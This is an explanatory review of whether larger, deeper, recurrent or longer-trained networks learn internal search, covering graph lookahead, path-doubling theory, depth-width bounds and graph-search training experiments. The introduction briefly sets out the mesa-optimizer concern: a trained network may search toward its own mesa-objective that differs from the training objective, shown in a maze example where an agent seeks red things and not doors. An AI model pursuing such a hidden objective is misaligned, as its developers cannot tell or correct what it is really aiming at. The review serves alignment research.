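# Does Scale Make Neural Networks Learn to Search? Experiments on Depth, Width, Recurrence and Training Compute

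## What it means for a network to learn search

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the network's outputs match a set of examples or earn enough reward, so nobody writes down the steps the network uses to turn an input into an answer. In a task with a goal, such as getting through a maze or choosing a chess move, the network may learn shortcut rules that usually pick a good action. It may instead learn to search, which means generating several possible courses of action, evaluating them and choosing one. Researchers have trained networks on graphs, mazes and puzzles to find out which they learn, and whether the answer changes when the network is larger, runs for longer on each problem, or trains for longer.

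People concerned with risks from advanced AI ask whether scale makes networks learn to search because of an argument by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A training algorithm is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through parameter settings. If the trained network is also an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer, and they call the objective that guides its search the mesa-objective. No programmer specifies the mesa-objective, so it may differ from the training objective. In their toy example, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek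 red things, and nobody can tell which until a maze has a blue door. If larger networks tend to learn search, developers might build mesa-optimizers without meaning to.

### A graph with eight vertices

A directed graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by one-way connections, called edges. Here is one with eight vertices and seven edges:

```
A → B → D → F
    B → E
A → C → G → H
```

The task is to start at A and name the first move, B or C, towards a given goal. Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues (2024) trained networks on larger problems of this kind in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. The network receives the graph as a shuffled list of edges rather than a picture, along with the start and the goal. The vertex names are random, so they don't indicate the route.

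If the goal is F, the rule "take the neighbour with the most edges" correctly picks B, because B touches three edges and C touches two. If the goal is H, the rule still picks B, because the edges at B and C are the same, but no route leads from B to H. The first move must be C, and the only way to find this out is to follow the paths, either forward from A or backward from H.

The rule is a heuristic, a shortcut that often gives the right answer without examining the steps ahead. It is a reasonable one, because a vertex with many edges tends to lead to many places. In this graph, four of the seven possible goals are reached through B (counting B itself), so a network that had learned only this rule would score 57% if every goal were equally likely. It would score far more if the training graphs happened to put most goals behind vertices with many edges. Other shortcuts are harder to spot.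 If the goal is G, the network can find the only edge into G and output the vertex it comes from, C, which is the correct first move. This works for every goal two steps from the start. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) excludes problems of that size from its tests for this reason.

To grade problems by difficulty, Saparov and colleagues define the lookahead of a problem as

L = min(|P|, max |Sᵢ|)

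where P is the path from the start to the goal, the Sᵢ are the other paths that leave the start and share no further vertex with P, and the bars count edges. For goal H, P is A→C→G→H, with three edges. The other paths are A→B→D→F, with three, and A→B→E, with two. The longest has three, so L = min(3, 3) = 3. For goal E, P has two edges and the path through C has three, so L = 2.

We take the minimum because we can be sure of the first move either by following the right path until it reaches the goal or by following every wrong path until it ends. Suppose we delete the edge from D to F and set the goal to H again. Both paths through B now end after two steps, which leaves C as the only choice, so L drops to 2 although H is still three steps away.

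The lookahead L describes the problem and doesn't constrain how a network solves it. Goal F also has L = 3, yet the most-edges rule gets it right without looking ahead. A high lookahead is therefore informative about a network only if the problems have no usable shortcut. One remedy is to use star graphs, in which several separate paths of equal length leave a central vertex, so neither the number of edges nor the length of a branch identifies the right first move.

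### Search, lookahead computation and plans

Suppose a network gets goal H right, along with thousands of similar cases on graphs without shortcuts. It may have searched, by following both branches out of A, comparing where they end, and choosing the one that reaches H. Or it may have started at H and stepped back through G and C to A, which uses information from three steps away but never produces a second candidate to compare. Both methods are lookahead computation, a broader term for any internal computation that uses information several steps ahead of the current decision, whether or not the network compares alternatives. Correct answers on a well-designed test are good evidence of lookahead computation, but showing that the network searched requires examining its internals.

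In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) make a related distinction between a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, and search, which requires choosing among several candidate plans by their predicted value. They found a plan in the internal state of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and could change the network's moves by editing that plan. They found no mechanism that compares plans, but they have low confidence in this negative result. Finding a plan in a network therefore does not show that the network arrived at it by search.

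Researchers disagree about whether a network's internals should count. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, question whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned to imitate a planning algorithm almost perfectly. They measure planning by behaviour instead. A planner should cope with a vast range of layouts, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has extra time to think. Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, define an optimizer by its internal algorithm, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer even though it keeps water in a bottle. Their criterion has to apply to the question about mesa-optimizers, because mesa-optimizers are defined by their internal structure. Behavioural signs remain useful, but a rich enough collection of heuristics might also produce them, a possibility that *Interpreting Emergent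 Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises about the type of network Guez and colleagues introduced.

### Depth, width, ticks and compute

Many of the experiments use transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (in the graph task, mostly vertex names) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each layer updates these vectors in two stages. In the attention stage, each token's vector takes in information from other tokens' vectors. In the feed-forward stage, the layer transforms each vector separately, and the result goes to the next layer. Depth is the number of layers a signal passes through in one forward pass, which is one run from input to output. Width is the size of each token's vector, which is also how the textbook *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) defines it. In networks that play grid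 puzzles, width is the size of each grid cell's vector.

Depth matters most directly for lookahead, because steps that depend on one another have to happen in order. Within a single pass, each layer can build only on the layers before it. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) measures the longest chain of computation in a model that does not pass through human-readable text. In a standard transformer, the length of this chain is proportional to the number of layers, and it has grown only slowly across openly released models in recent years. Language models can get past this limit by writing out intermediate reasoning before the answer (a chain of thought), because they run another forward pass for each new token. Tests of search inside a single pass must therefore require the model to answer immediately.

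Parameter counts follow from depth and width. In a standard layer of width d, attention uses four d × d tables of numbers, and the feed-forward stage, which expands the vector to four times its size and shrinks it again, uses another 8d². That makes 12d² per layer, and for the whole network

N ≈ 12 × layers × d²

which is the approximation in Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. With eight layers of width 128 it gives 1.57 million, close to the 1.6 million that Xu and colleagues report for a network of that shape.

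A training step is one update of the parameters, made after the network has processed a batch of examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations across all training steps. In a network with N parameters, the forward pass uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or about 2N operations. The backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change, takes about 4N operations per token. With B tokens in a batch and S steps, training compute is C ≈ 6NBS.

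Recurrent networks add another quantity, the number of times they apply the same layers. The Sokoban networks of Guez and colleagues take in the current position and run a stack of layers several times before each move. Each run is called a tick. In their notation, DRC(3,3) has three layers with separate parameters and runs three ticks per move, so it performs nine layer applications in sequence before acting. A looped transformer also applies some or all of its layers repeatedly within one forward pass.

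### Why it is hard to vary one thing alone

The table below shows five ways to change the network with eight layers of width 128. The figures come from the two formulas and leave out minor computation, such as the part of attention that grows with input length. Each network trains on the same number of examples, except in the row about training steps.

| Change | Layers applied in sequence | Width | Parameters | Training compute (original = 1) |
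|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 128 | 1.57 million | 1 |
| Twice the layers | 16 | 128 | 3.15 million | 2 |
| Twice the width | 8 | 256 | 6.29 million | 4 |
| Twice the layers, narrower | 16 | 90 | 1.56 million | 1 |
| Same layers, run twice | 16 | 128 | 1.57 million | 2 |
| Twice the training steps | 8 | 128 | 1.57 million | 2 |

If the sixteen-layer network of width 128 solves graphs that the original cannot, the reason may be the longer chain of steps, the extra parameters or the extra compute. Experimenters have to choose which of these to hold fixed, and whichever they choose, something else changes.

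If the number of parameters is fixed, a deeper network must be narrower. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) compares five networks of 100,000 parameters, with one layer of width 125, two of 89, four of 63, eight of 45, or ten of 40. They reached similar accuracy on its graph tasks, but the shallow ones ran much faster, probably because graphics processors can handle the whole width of a layer at once but must process the layers one after another. If the ten-layer network had failed, though, its small width could have been the cause as easily as its depth. *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (2023) avoids part of this problem. To offset the added layers, it shrinks only the inside of the feed-forward stage and keeps the sizes of the token vectors and the attention stage unchanged.

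The shape of a network seems to matter little for ordinary language modelling. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss (the average prediction error) of a model with 48 layers of width 1,600. Shape could still matter for search, because loss is averaged over all the text a model predicts, and the rare predictions that need a long chain of dependent steps could get much worse with little effect on that average.

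Looping adds depth without adding parameters, but each pass still takes computation. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) points out that running one block of layers r times takes as many operations as running r different blocks once each. Repetition also doesn't fully replace separate layers, at least for predicting text. In the paper's experiments, a model with 410 million parameters that ran its shared block four times did about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion. *SMELT* (2026) gives the example of a twelve-layer model that runs its middle six layers twice and so executes eighteen. The looped model has to be narrower to use the same computation as an unlooped one. Narrowing it removes parameters, which the experimenters restore by adding "experts", alternative feed-forward blocks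 of which each token uses only a few.

A more modest solution is to compare the looped network with two others. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compares one layer run twelve times with a single layer run once, which has the same number of parameters, and with twelve different layers, which need the same computation. Any gain over the single layer comes from repetition, and any shortfall against the twelve layers comes from sharing parameters. The Sokoban networks DRC(9,1), DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,9) allow a similar comparison, because all three apply nine layers per move but have nine, three and one layers' worth of separate parameters, respectively.

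### Three questions inside "does scale help?"

Even a clean comparison can address different questions, about expressivity, learnability or efficiency. Expressivity is whether any setting of the parameters would make a network of this size carry out the algorithm. A mathematician can sometimes settle this without training anything, by constructing such a setting or proving that none exists. Learnability is whether ordinary training finds a setting that works, which depends on the data, the training objective and luck. Each run begins from random parameters, determined by a number called the seed, and runs that differ only in their seed can end very differently, so a single failure is weak evidence that the network can't learn the algorithm. Efficiency is whether the larger network needs less data or less compute when training does succeed.

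Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, show that a transformer can fail to learn an algorithm it is able to express. They trained two-layer transformers to tell which pairs of vertices in a graph are connected. The networks almost always got every pair right on new random graphs of the kind used in training, but almost never did on graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices. Yet their analysis of a simplified transformer shows that two layers can handle paths of up to nine steps, the longest in these chains. Training had instead produced a shortcut based on how many edges each vertex has, much like the rule that favors B over C, and adding layers did not fix the problem.

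If a network learns a task and no shortcut explains its success, the result shows that a network of that size can express a solution (expressivity) and that training on that data can find one (learnability). A failure could come from a lack of either, and a larger network is certain to fix only a lack of expressivity.

Increasing a network's size can make it more efficient in data but less efficient in compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger language models reach a given loss after fewer examples. But a network with four times the parameters that needs half the examples still uses twice the compute. Saparov and colleagues observed something similar in a variant of their graph task, where larger models learned from fewer examples but used many more operations. Whether scale helps in such cases depends on whether data or hardware is in short supply.

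## Theory: how much depth search needs and whether training finds it

A transformer that followed a path one edge per layer would need as many layers as the path has edges, so with a few dozen layers it could look only a few dozen steps ahead in a single pass. Most theoretical results about transformers and graphs build on a method that needs far fewer layers.

### Path doubling

Suppose a network stores, for every vertex, the set of vertices within a certain distance of it. Each set starts with the vertex itself and its direct successors, so it covers one edge. In each round, the network merges each vertex's set with the sets of all the vertices in it. If the sets covered r edges before the round, they cover 2r after it, because a path of 2r edges consists of r edges to a midpoint and r edges onward. A path of 16 edges takes four rounds, compared with 16 steps if traced one edge at a time.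 A path of 1,000 edges takes ten rounds.

In the graph with eight vertices, the sets for B and C start as {B, D, E} and {C, G}. After one round they are {B, D, E, F} and {C, G, H}. If the goal is H, the network can now choose the first move from A by checking which neighbour's set contains H. Saparov and colleagues found that transformers they had trained to find paths merge sets in a similar way.

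Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show how a transformer can carry out path doubling exactly. In slightly changed notation, let Rₗ(i, j) mean that a path of at most 2ˡ edges leads from i to j. Then

```
R₀(i, j)        if i = j or an edge leads from i to j
Mₗ₊₁(i, k, j)   if Rₗ(i, k) and Rₗ(k, j)
Rₗ₊₁(i, j)      if Mₗ₊₁(i, k, j) for some vertex k
```

where k is the midpoint. Their transformer has a token for each pair (i, j) and a blank token for each triple (i, k, j). One layer computes M from R and the next computes R from M, so each round takes two layers. Another 18 layers do the bookkeeping, such as working out which pair or triple each token stands for. The total for n vertices is 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers. By this formula, 32 layers are enough to decide whether one vertex leads to another in any graph of up to 128 vertices, and 80 layers are enough for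 2.1 billion vertices.

Doubling reduces the depth needed but requires much more parallel work. Step-by-step tracing stores only the current vertex, while doubling stores a set for every vertex, since any of them might be a midpoint. At 128 vertices the construction uses about 2.1 million blank tokens, though trained networks may need less computation. The method also assumes that the input lists the whole graph. In a puzzle such as Sokoban, the vertices would be game positions, and there are far too many to store a set for each. For some problems, the method probably doesn't work at all. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that, under a standard conjecture, transformers of logarithmic depth cannot evaluate arbitrary logic circuits, where each gate may depend on a long chain of earlier ones.

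### Is logarithmic depth necessary?

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) shows that a transformer with depth proportional to log D can find the connected parts of an undirected graph, where D is the largest distance between two connected vertices. The proof compares transformers with clusters of computers in which each machine has a small memory. In each round, every machine can run any computation on its own memory and then send messages to the others. Attention can deliver one round's messages in one layer, so a transformer with R + 1 layers can simulate a cluster that runs for R rounds. The result then follows from known cluster algorithms. It implies that even a large graph needs few layers if its paths are short.

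Conversely, a cluster can simulate a narrow transformer in a number of rounds proportional to the transformer's depth, so a very shallow transformer that solves connectivity would yield a very fast cluster algorithm. Computer scientists conjecture that no such algorithm exists, even for distinguishing one cycle of N vertices from two cycles of N/2 vertices each. If this one-versus-two-cycle conjecture holds, depth must grow at least in proportion to log D unless width grows almost as fast as D.

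Merrill and Sabharwal's lower bound rests on a different unproved assumption, that directed connectivity lies outside a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve when their gates can count. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer of fixed depth, with width at most polynomial in the input length, can solve only problems in TC⁰. If directed connectivity lies outside the class, as complexity theorists expect, no fixed number of layers is enough to solve it on graphs of every size, even with polynomial width.

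Ye and colleagues prove their bound without such a conjecture, but only for a simplified transformer with no negative weights. With L layers, it can solve connectivity on every undirected graph whose largest distance is at most 3ᴸ, but whatever its weights, it fails on some graph where that distance is 3ᴸ + 1. The distance triples with each layer because attention itself joins two sets of vertices. If each vertex's set covers the vertices within r edges, a vertex can attend to any vertex whose set overlaps its own, up to 2r edges away, and add that vertex's set, which extends r edges further. Trained networks came very close to this limit, although they were allowed to have negative weights. Two-layer networks were over 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 edges apart, and three-layer networks on pairs up to 27 edges apart. Both were unreliable at greater distances.

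### What extra width can buy

*Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) shows that a wide enough network can avoid logarithmic depth. Two layers with width proportional to n can tell one cycle of n vertices from two cycles of half the size. Such a graph has only n edges, so attention can collect them all in a single token's vector, and the feed-forward stage then computes the answer. A general graph can have around n² edges, too many to fit in a vector of that width. For general graphs, the paper sketches a variant that compresses each vertex's edges with a random projection and solves connectivity with high probability, using a width of n times a power of log n.

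This appears to contradict Merrill and Sabharwal, whose argument implies that polynomial width is not enough at fixed depth, but the two papers make different assumptions about the feed-forward stage. Merrill and Sabharwal give it one hidden layer, as in standard transformers. Yehudai and colleagues let it compute any function of a token's vector, so it can run an entire graph algorithm once the whole graph is in one vector. Their network has only two attention layers, but if the conjecture about TC⁰ is right, the feed-forward stage must itself be deep to do the sequential work. We should therefore not expect width to replace depth as easily in an ordinary transformer.

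Width can still be a bottleneck. Suppose each token lists one vertex's edges and the task is to find two vertices with edges in both directions between them. Yehudai and colleagues prove, without relying on an unproven conjecture, that the product of width, heads (the parallel attention units in a layer), layers and bits of precision must then grow at least in proportion to n, because a narrow vector cannot hold a long list of edges. If no vertex has more than d edges, a single layer with width of order d log n is enough.

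Finding shortest paths may take more width than deciding whether any path exists. In *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024) construct transformers of logarithmic depth for both problems. For an input of length N, their construction for connectivity works with a width of any small power of N, while the one for shortest paths requires a width above √N. They do not prove that every transformer of this depth needs that much width for shortest paths. For a network with only one layer, they prove, again without relying on a conjecture, that either problem requires a total width across all heads of nearly order N.

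### Depth and width in trained networks

Two of these papers also train networks to see whether depth and width matter as much in practice as in theory. Both use tasks with a single chain to follow, so they test long sequential computation but not choosing between branches.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky use a task called k-hop. A network reads a string of letters, finds the previous occurrence of the last letter, and moves to the letter after it. It then repeats this from the new letter, for k hops in total. In the string *baebcabebdea*, the last *a* leads to a *b*, and that *b* leads to a *c*, so the answer for k = 2 is *c*. They construct a transformer that does this with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, so each added layer doubles the number of hops it can make. Trained networks followed the same rule closely. Those with four layers did well up to k = 4, those with five up to k = 8, and those with six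 up to k = 16, the longest chain in the experiment. Their attention patterns also resembled those in the construction. Doubling both the width, from 128 to 256, and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer, but a three-layer network of width 256 has three times the parameters of a four-layer network of width 128. The benefit of width may also depend on the strings being only 100 letters long, because vectors of that width can store much of the input.

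Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks to keep track of a running product of permutations, meaning the order of five objects after a sequence of rearrangements. For each shape they took the best of several seeds and recorded the longest sequence on which it stayed at least 95% accurate. The results fit

layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8  (width fixed at 512)

n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7  (depth fixed at 6 layers)

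where n is the sequence length and w the width. Both lines give a length of about 23 for six layers of width 512. If we quadruple the parameters by using 24 layers, the first line gives about 313. If we quadruple them by doubling the width instead, the second gives about 30. The second line comes from only four widths, but the gap is large, and the two enlarged networks have the same number of parameters and need about the same computation per token.

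### Depth-first search in two layers

A network can write out a search over many forward passes instead of fitting it all into one. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) analyses a transformer that performs depth-first search this way. Depth-first search follows one path until it reaches the goal or a dead end, and from a dead end it backs up to the last vertex with an untried branch. Each forward pass produces one move, and the list of moves so far records which vertices the search has visited.

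Ma and Sojoudi prove a lower bound for one basic step, finding where an edge leads. The network reads a list of edges followed by a vertex with exactly one outgoing edge, and must name the vertex at the other end. On dense graphs with N vertices, a single layer needs a representation size (the product of heads, width and bits of precision) of order N². This is because an edge's start and end are separate tokens. With one layer, the token for the end cannot yet contain the start, so the last token has to gather a summary of the whole list, which can hold about N² bits of information.

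A second layer removes the difficulty. The first layer copies into each token the one before it, so the token for an edge's end also holds the edge's start. The second layer can then look up the edges that start at the current vertex. One of its two heads gives a high score to each vertex the search could move to next and cancels that score for vertices already visited. The other gives a lower score to the vertex from which the search arrived. The network moves forward whenever it can and otherwise backs up. This full depth-first search needs a representation size of order N log N. For 100 vertices, N² is 10,000 and N log₂ N is about 664, leaving out constant factors. The saving is in the amount of information attention passes to one token, and Ma and Sojoudi do not claim that the two-layer network has fewer parameters or runs faster.

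More layers let the network look ahead before each written move. For k ≥ 3, Ma and Sojoudi construct a k-layer transformer that checks whether the goal lies within 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps through an unvisited neighbour. The first layer copies tokens, the second finds everything one step away, each of the next k − 3 layers doubles that distance, and the last layer chooses the move.

| Layers (k) | Doubling layers | Distance covered from each neighbour | Lookahead horizon (steps) |
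|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 7 | 4 | 16 | 17 |
| 8 | 5 | 32 | 33 |

In the graph with eight vertices, the goal H is three steps from the start A. The four-layer network detects that C leads to H and writes C, G, H. The three-layer network looks only two steps ahead, which is not far enough to detect H, so it takes the first neighbour in alphabetical order. It writes eleven moves instead of three: B, D, F, D, B, E, B, A, C, G, H. The extra depth does not always help this much, because the network checks only whether a neighbour is close enough to the goal. If several are, it takes the first in order, even when another is closer. Ma and Sojoudi therefore do not claim that the number of written moves falls exponentially with depth, or that the network finds shortest paths.

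### A proof that training finds the two-layer method

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can produce the two-layer search. They analyse gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The training data consist of correctly written searches on one pattern of graph, a short chain leading to a hub with several dead-end branches. Each search visits every branch and returns, and every assignment of names to the vertices is equally likely.

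This symmetry makes the proof possible. Because no vertex name is special, each of the four trainable tables of numbers keeps one value along its diagonal and another everywhere else, so the proof has to track only eight numbers during training. Ma and Sojoudi show that after training time t, the score for moving forward grows like 2 log t and the score for backing up grows like log t. The network therefore learns both moves and prefers moving forward. Its loss tends to zero on every directed graph with N vertices, including graphs unlike the training pattern. In a simulation with 16 vertices, the network eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test situations from 300 random graphs.

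The proof makes strong assumptions, though. The first layer and much of the second are fixed in their final form, so training only has to find where the second layer's heads should attend. Those heads start from a carefully chosen symmetric state, and the examples include every move of the search, including the backtracking. The proof also covers only the two-layer network, so it does not show that training would find the doubling layers that give the larger horizons.

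### The cycle task

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how training can go wrong when the examples contain only the answer. In its cycle task, the graph is either one cycle of 2n vertices or two separate cycles of n. The network sees the edges and two marked vertices, and must say whether a path connects them. In the single cycle, the marked vertices are always n edges apart. Every vertex has the same number of edges, so counting the edges at each vertex does not reveal the answer.

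Any n − 1 edges have the same statistical distribution in both kinds of graph. For n = 7, a network that used six of the fourteen edges would do no better than guessing. Gradient descent works by small improvements, but here a partial solution doesn't improve on guessing, so there is no direction in which to improve. Learning to tell whether a group of bits contains an odd number of ones is hard for the same reason, because knowing all but one of the bits doesn't help predict the answer.

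Abbe and colleagues formalize this idea as the globality degree, the smallest number of input tokens that, combined with how often each token occurs in the input, give useful information about the answer. For the cycle task it is at least n. They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to beat guessing only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They prove this for a variant of the task with either one cycle of 3n vertices or three cycles of n. The proof covers transformers of any polynomial size, and assumes random initial weights and a form of gradient descent that averages over all possible examples. Under these assumptions, adding layers or width does not make the task efficiently learnable, even though a network of logarithmic depth could express the solution.

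The experiments used models with 10 million, 25 million and 85 million parameters, trained on 512 new examples at each step. The number of steps needed to reach 95% accuracy grew roughly exponentially with n. When n was 7 or more, the smallest model failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps, or about 51 million examples. A distance of seven takes only three rounds of doubling, so lack of depth is unlikely to explain the failure. However, the experiments compared models by total parameters and did not separate the effects of depth and width.

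*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) finds a similar gap on a related problem, applying functions one after another k times. It shows that a transformer can express the task with a number of layers proportional to log k, but a learner that relies on averages over examples, as gradient descent largely does, needs data or computation exponential in k.

### How the training data can remove the barrier

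One solution is to include the intermediate steps in the training data. When Abbe and colleagues trained a model on written depth-first searches, it learned the cycle task easily, because each new token depends on only a few earlier ones. They also prove that the barrier remains if the model can write any intermediate steps but the training data doesn't show what to write. The written searches in Ma and Sojoudi's proof are therefore an important assumption.

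Easier examples may also help. In the cycle task, connected vertices are always n edges apart, so a network gets no reward for learning to join two edges, then four. A random graph contains pairs at many distances, and a network can learn the early rounds of doubling from the closer pairs. But random graphs also allow shortcuts. Abbe and colleagues found that a transformer quickly passed 80% accuracy on random graphs with 24 vertices, apparently by using the number of edges at each vertex.

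Ye and colleagues explain when training favors the shortcut over the doubling method. If two connected vertices are farther apart than the network can trace, the doubling method gives the wrong answer and only the shortcut can reduce the loss, so such pairs strengthen the shortcut. If all connected pairs are within reach, the shortcut mainly connects vertices that have no path between them, and training suppresses it. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs with distances above nine, a standard two-layer transformer learned to handle the pairs of ten-vertex chains on which it had previously failed. Training problems can also be too easy. A one-layer network, which can trace at most three edges, learned a method that failed on longer distances when it was trained only on shorter ones. A deeper network can trace longer paths but still needs examples that require them, which may be why adding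 layers did not help in their earlier experiments.

### What to expect from a sweep

Theory predicts that in a depth sweep (a set of training runs that vary only the number of layers), the longest path the network can handle will grow exponentially, doubling with each fixed number of added layers. This assumes that the training data cover a range of distances and offer no shortcut. The number of layers needed for each doubling depends on the task and on how efficiently the network uses them.

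| Source | Task | Layers per doubling | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Undirected connectivity | 0.6 | Proof for a simplified transformer; trained networks |
| Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky | k-hop | 1 | Construction; trained networks |
| Ma and Sojoudi | Checking for a nearby goal | 1 | Construction |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Directed connectivity | 2 | Construction |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Running product of permutations | 4.8 | Trained networks |

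A width sweep should show much smaller gains once the vectors are large enough to hold the sets of vertices. In the two trained comparisons, doubling the width gave about the same gain as adding one layer, or about seven more steps in a sequence. Gains can be larger when the width approaches the number of vertices, because a single token can then hold much of the graph. Experiments on small graphs may therefore make width look more useful than it would be on large ones. These theorems also don't rule out that width might make training easier without changing what the network can express.

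If every training problem has the same large lookahead, both sweeps may show no improvement. The cycle task suggests that such networks can fail at lookaheads well below what their depth allows. To find out whether a network has too few layers or training failed to find a solution, an experimenter can train the same network on a mixture of easy and hard problems. If it then solves the hard ones, it had enough layers.

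## Graph search from scratch with mixed difficulty

Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on a mixture of easy and hard graph problems, designed so that shortcuts would not work. Some networks learned to solve almost every problem. Training failed more often on larger graphs, and making the networks up to 67 times larger did not consistently help. The researchers concluded that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search. Their evidence that small transformers can learn to solve these problems is strong, but their evidence about scale is weaker because of how they enlarged the networks.

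### The task and the graphs

As in the introduction's example, the network must output the first move towards a goal in a single forward pass. The graphs have no cycles, and a path always leads from the start to the goal. Each edge takes three tokens (a marker and two vertex names) and the question takes five, so an input of 128 tokens has room for 41 edges. If several paths lead to the goal, the training label comes from one chosen at random, but in testing any correct next vertex counts.

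A program generates new problems throughout training and discards any that match a test problem, so the network never runs out of examples and cannot succeed by memorizing them. Saparov and colleagues compared three ways of generating the graphs.

The "naive" generator places the vertices in a line and draws edges into each vertex from randomly chosen earlier ones. A vertex receives one edge with probability 5/8, and two, three or four with probability 1/8 each. The generator then picks a start and a goal at random. Most problems have a lookahead of one or two. With 41 vertices, lookaheads above six are possible but almost never occur.

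The "star" generator makes star graphs, with the start at the center and the goal at the end of one path. The number of paths and their length vary, so the training data include both easy and hard stars.

The "balanced" generator first picks a lookahead L uniformly from the values that fit. It draws a chain of L edges from the start to the goal, and one or more other chains of L or L + 1 edges from the start. A graph with only these chains would allow shortcuts, because the start would be the only vertex with no incoming edge and every other vertex would have exactly one. The generator therefore adds a chain that leads into the start, and more vertices with random edges to and from the rest of the graph. With 41 vertices, the largest possible lookahead is 20, because two chains of 20 edges from the start use all the vertices.

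The first networks had six layers, one attention head per layer, and a width of 16. That width understates the size of each token's vector, which also had a separate entry for every vertex name and every input position. With 41 vertices and 128 positions, the full vector had at least 185 entries, so even these small networks had enough room to record which other vertices each vertex leads to.

### What the networks learned from each kind of graph

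Saparov and colleagues trained one network on each of the three kinds of graph and a fourth on balanced graphs with lookaheads of at most 12. They trained each network on 883 million examples. The table shows how often each network predicted a correct next vertex on new problems.

| Trained on | Naive graphs | Star graphs | Balanced, L = 4 | L = 5 | L = 12 | L = 14 | L = 16 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
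| Naive | 99% | 81% | 93% | 26% | 40% | 51% | 50% | 49% |
| Star | 65% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Balanced, L up to 20 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Balanced, L up to 12 | 99% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 67% | 49% |

The network trained on naive graphs got 99% of new naive graphs right, so it would have seemed to have learned the task if tested on those alone. On balanced graphs, its accuracy fell sharply between lookaheads of four and five. The rise from 26% to about 50% at higher lookaheads reflects easier guessing. From a lookahead of 14 onward, 41 vertices leave room for only two branches, so a network that guesses between them is right half the time.

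The network trained on all balanced lookaheads scored at least 96% at each. It had the same depth and width as the one trained on naive graphs, so the difference came from the data. A small transformer can therefore learn to look 20 steps ahead in a single pass.

The star-trained network did almost as well on balanced graphs but scored only 65% on naive ones. Balanced graphs resemble stars with extra edges, while naive graphs have branches of many shapes.

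The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 got 99% accuracy at 13, 96% at 14 and 84% at 15, and was close to guessing by 17. It had learned a method that worked slightly beyond its training range, but not a general procedure for paths of any length.

To check that the results didn't depend on how the graphs were written, Saparov and colleagues also turned each edge into a sentence such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus." The network then had to give the next step in a proof. Training went much the same way, and the network had more difficulty with larger graphs.

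### The algorithm inside the networks

High accuracy does not show how a network finds its answer. Saparov and colleagues suspected that their networks used what they call path merging. This is the path-doubling method from the theory, except that merging two sets of vertices need not double the distance.

They tested this by tracing how information moved through a trained network on individual problems. An attention weight controls how much information one token takes from another. The researchers set each weight in the last layer to zero, and separately to a high value. If the network's score for its chosen answer fell, they marked that transfer as important. They did the same in earlier layers, where they also marked transfers that affected the important ones in the last layer.

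They then worked out what each important transfer depended on. An attention weight comes from a match between two vectors, one computed from the receiving token and one from the sending token. The researchers replaced a vertex name in the input with an unused name, or erased the code for a token's position, and measured how much the match changed. A large change meant the token held information about that vertex or position. Starting from the first layer, they could follow each piece of information from token to token until it reached the answer.

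A problem counted as explained by path merging if, for every vertex on the correct path, an unbroken series of merges carried its information to the final token. The network trained on all balanced lookaheads met this test on 92% to 99% of problems, depending on the lookahead. An untrained network met it on 5% of the easiest problems and none of the others, so the method does not find path merging in every network.

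However, the test does not show that path merging determines the answer. The table compares accuracy with the share of problems that passed the test, and the two were measured on separate samples.

| Trained on | Lookahead | Correct answers | Explained by path merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, L up to 20 | 19 | 98% | 92% |
| Balanced, L up to 12 | 12 | 100% | 99% |
| Balanced, L up to 12 | 19 | 50% | 84% |
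| Naive | 6 | 28% | 87% |

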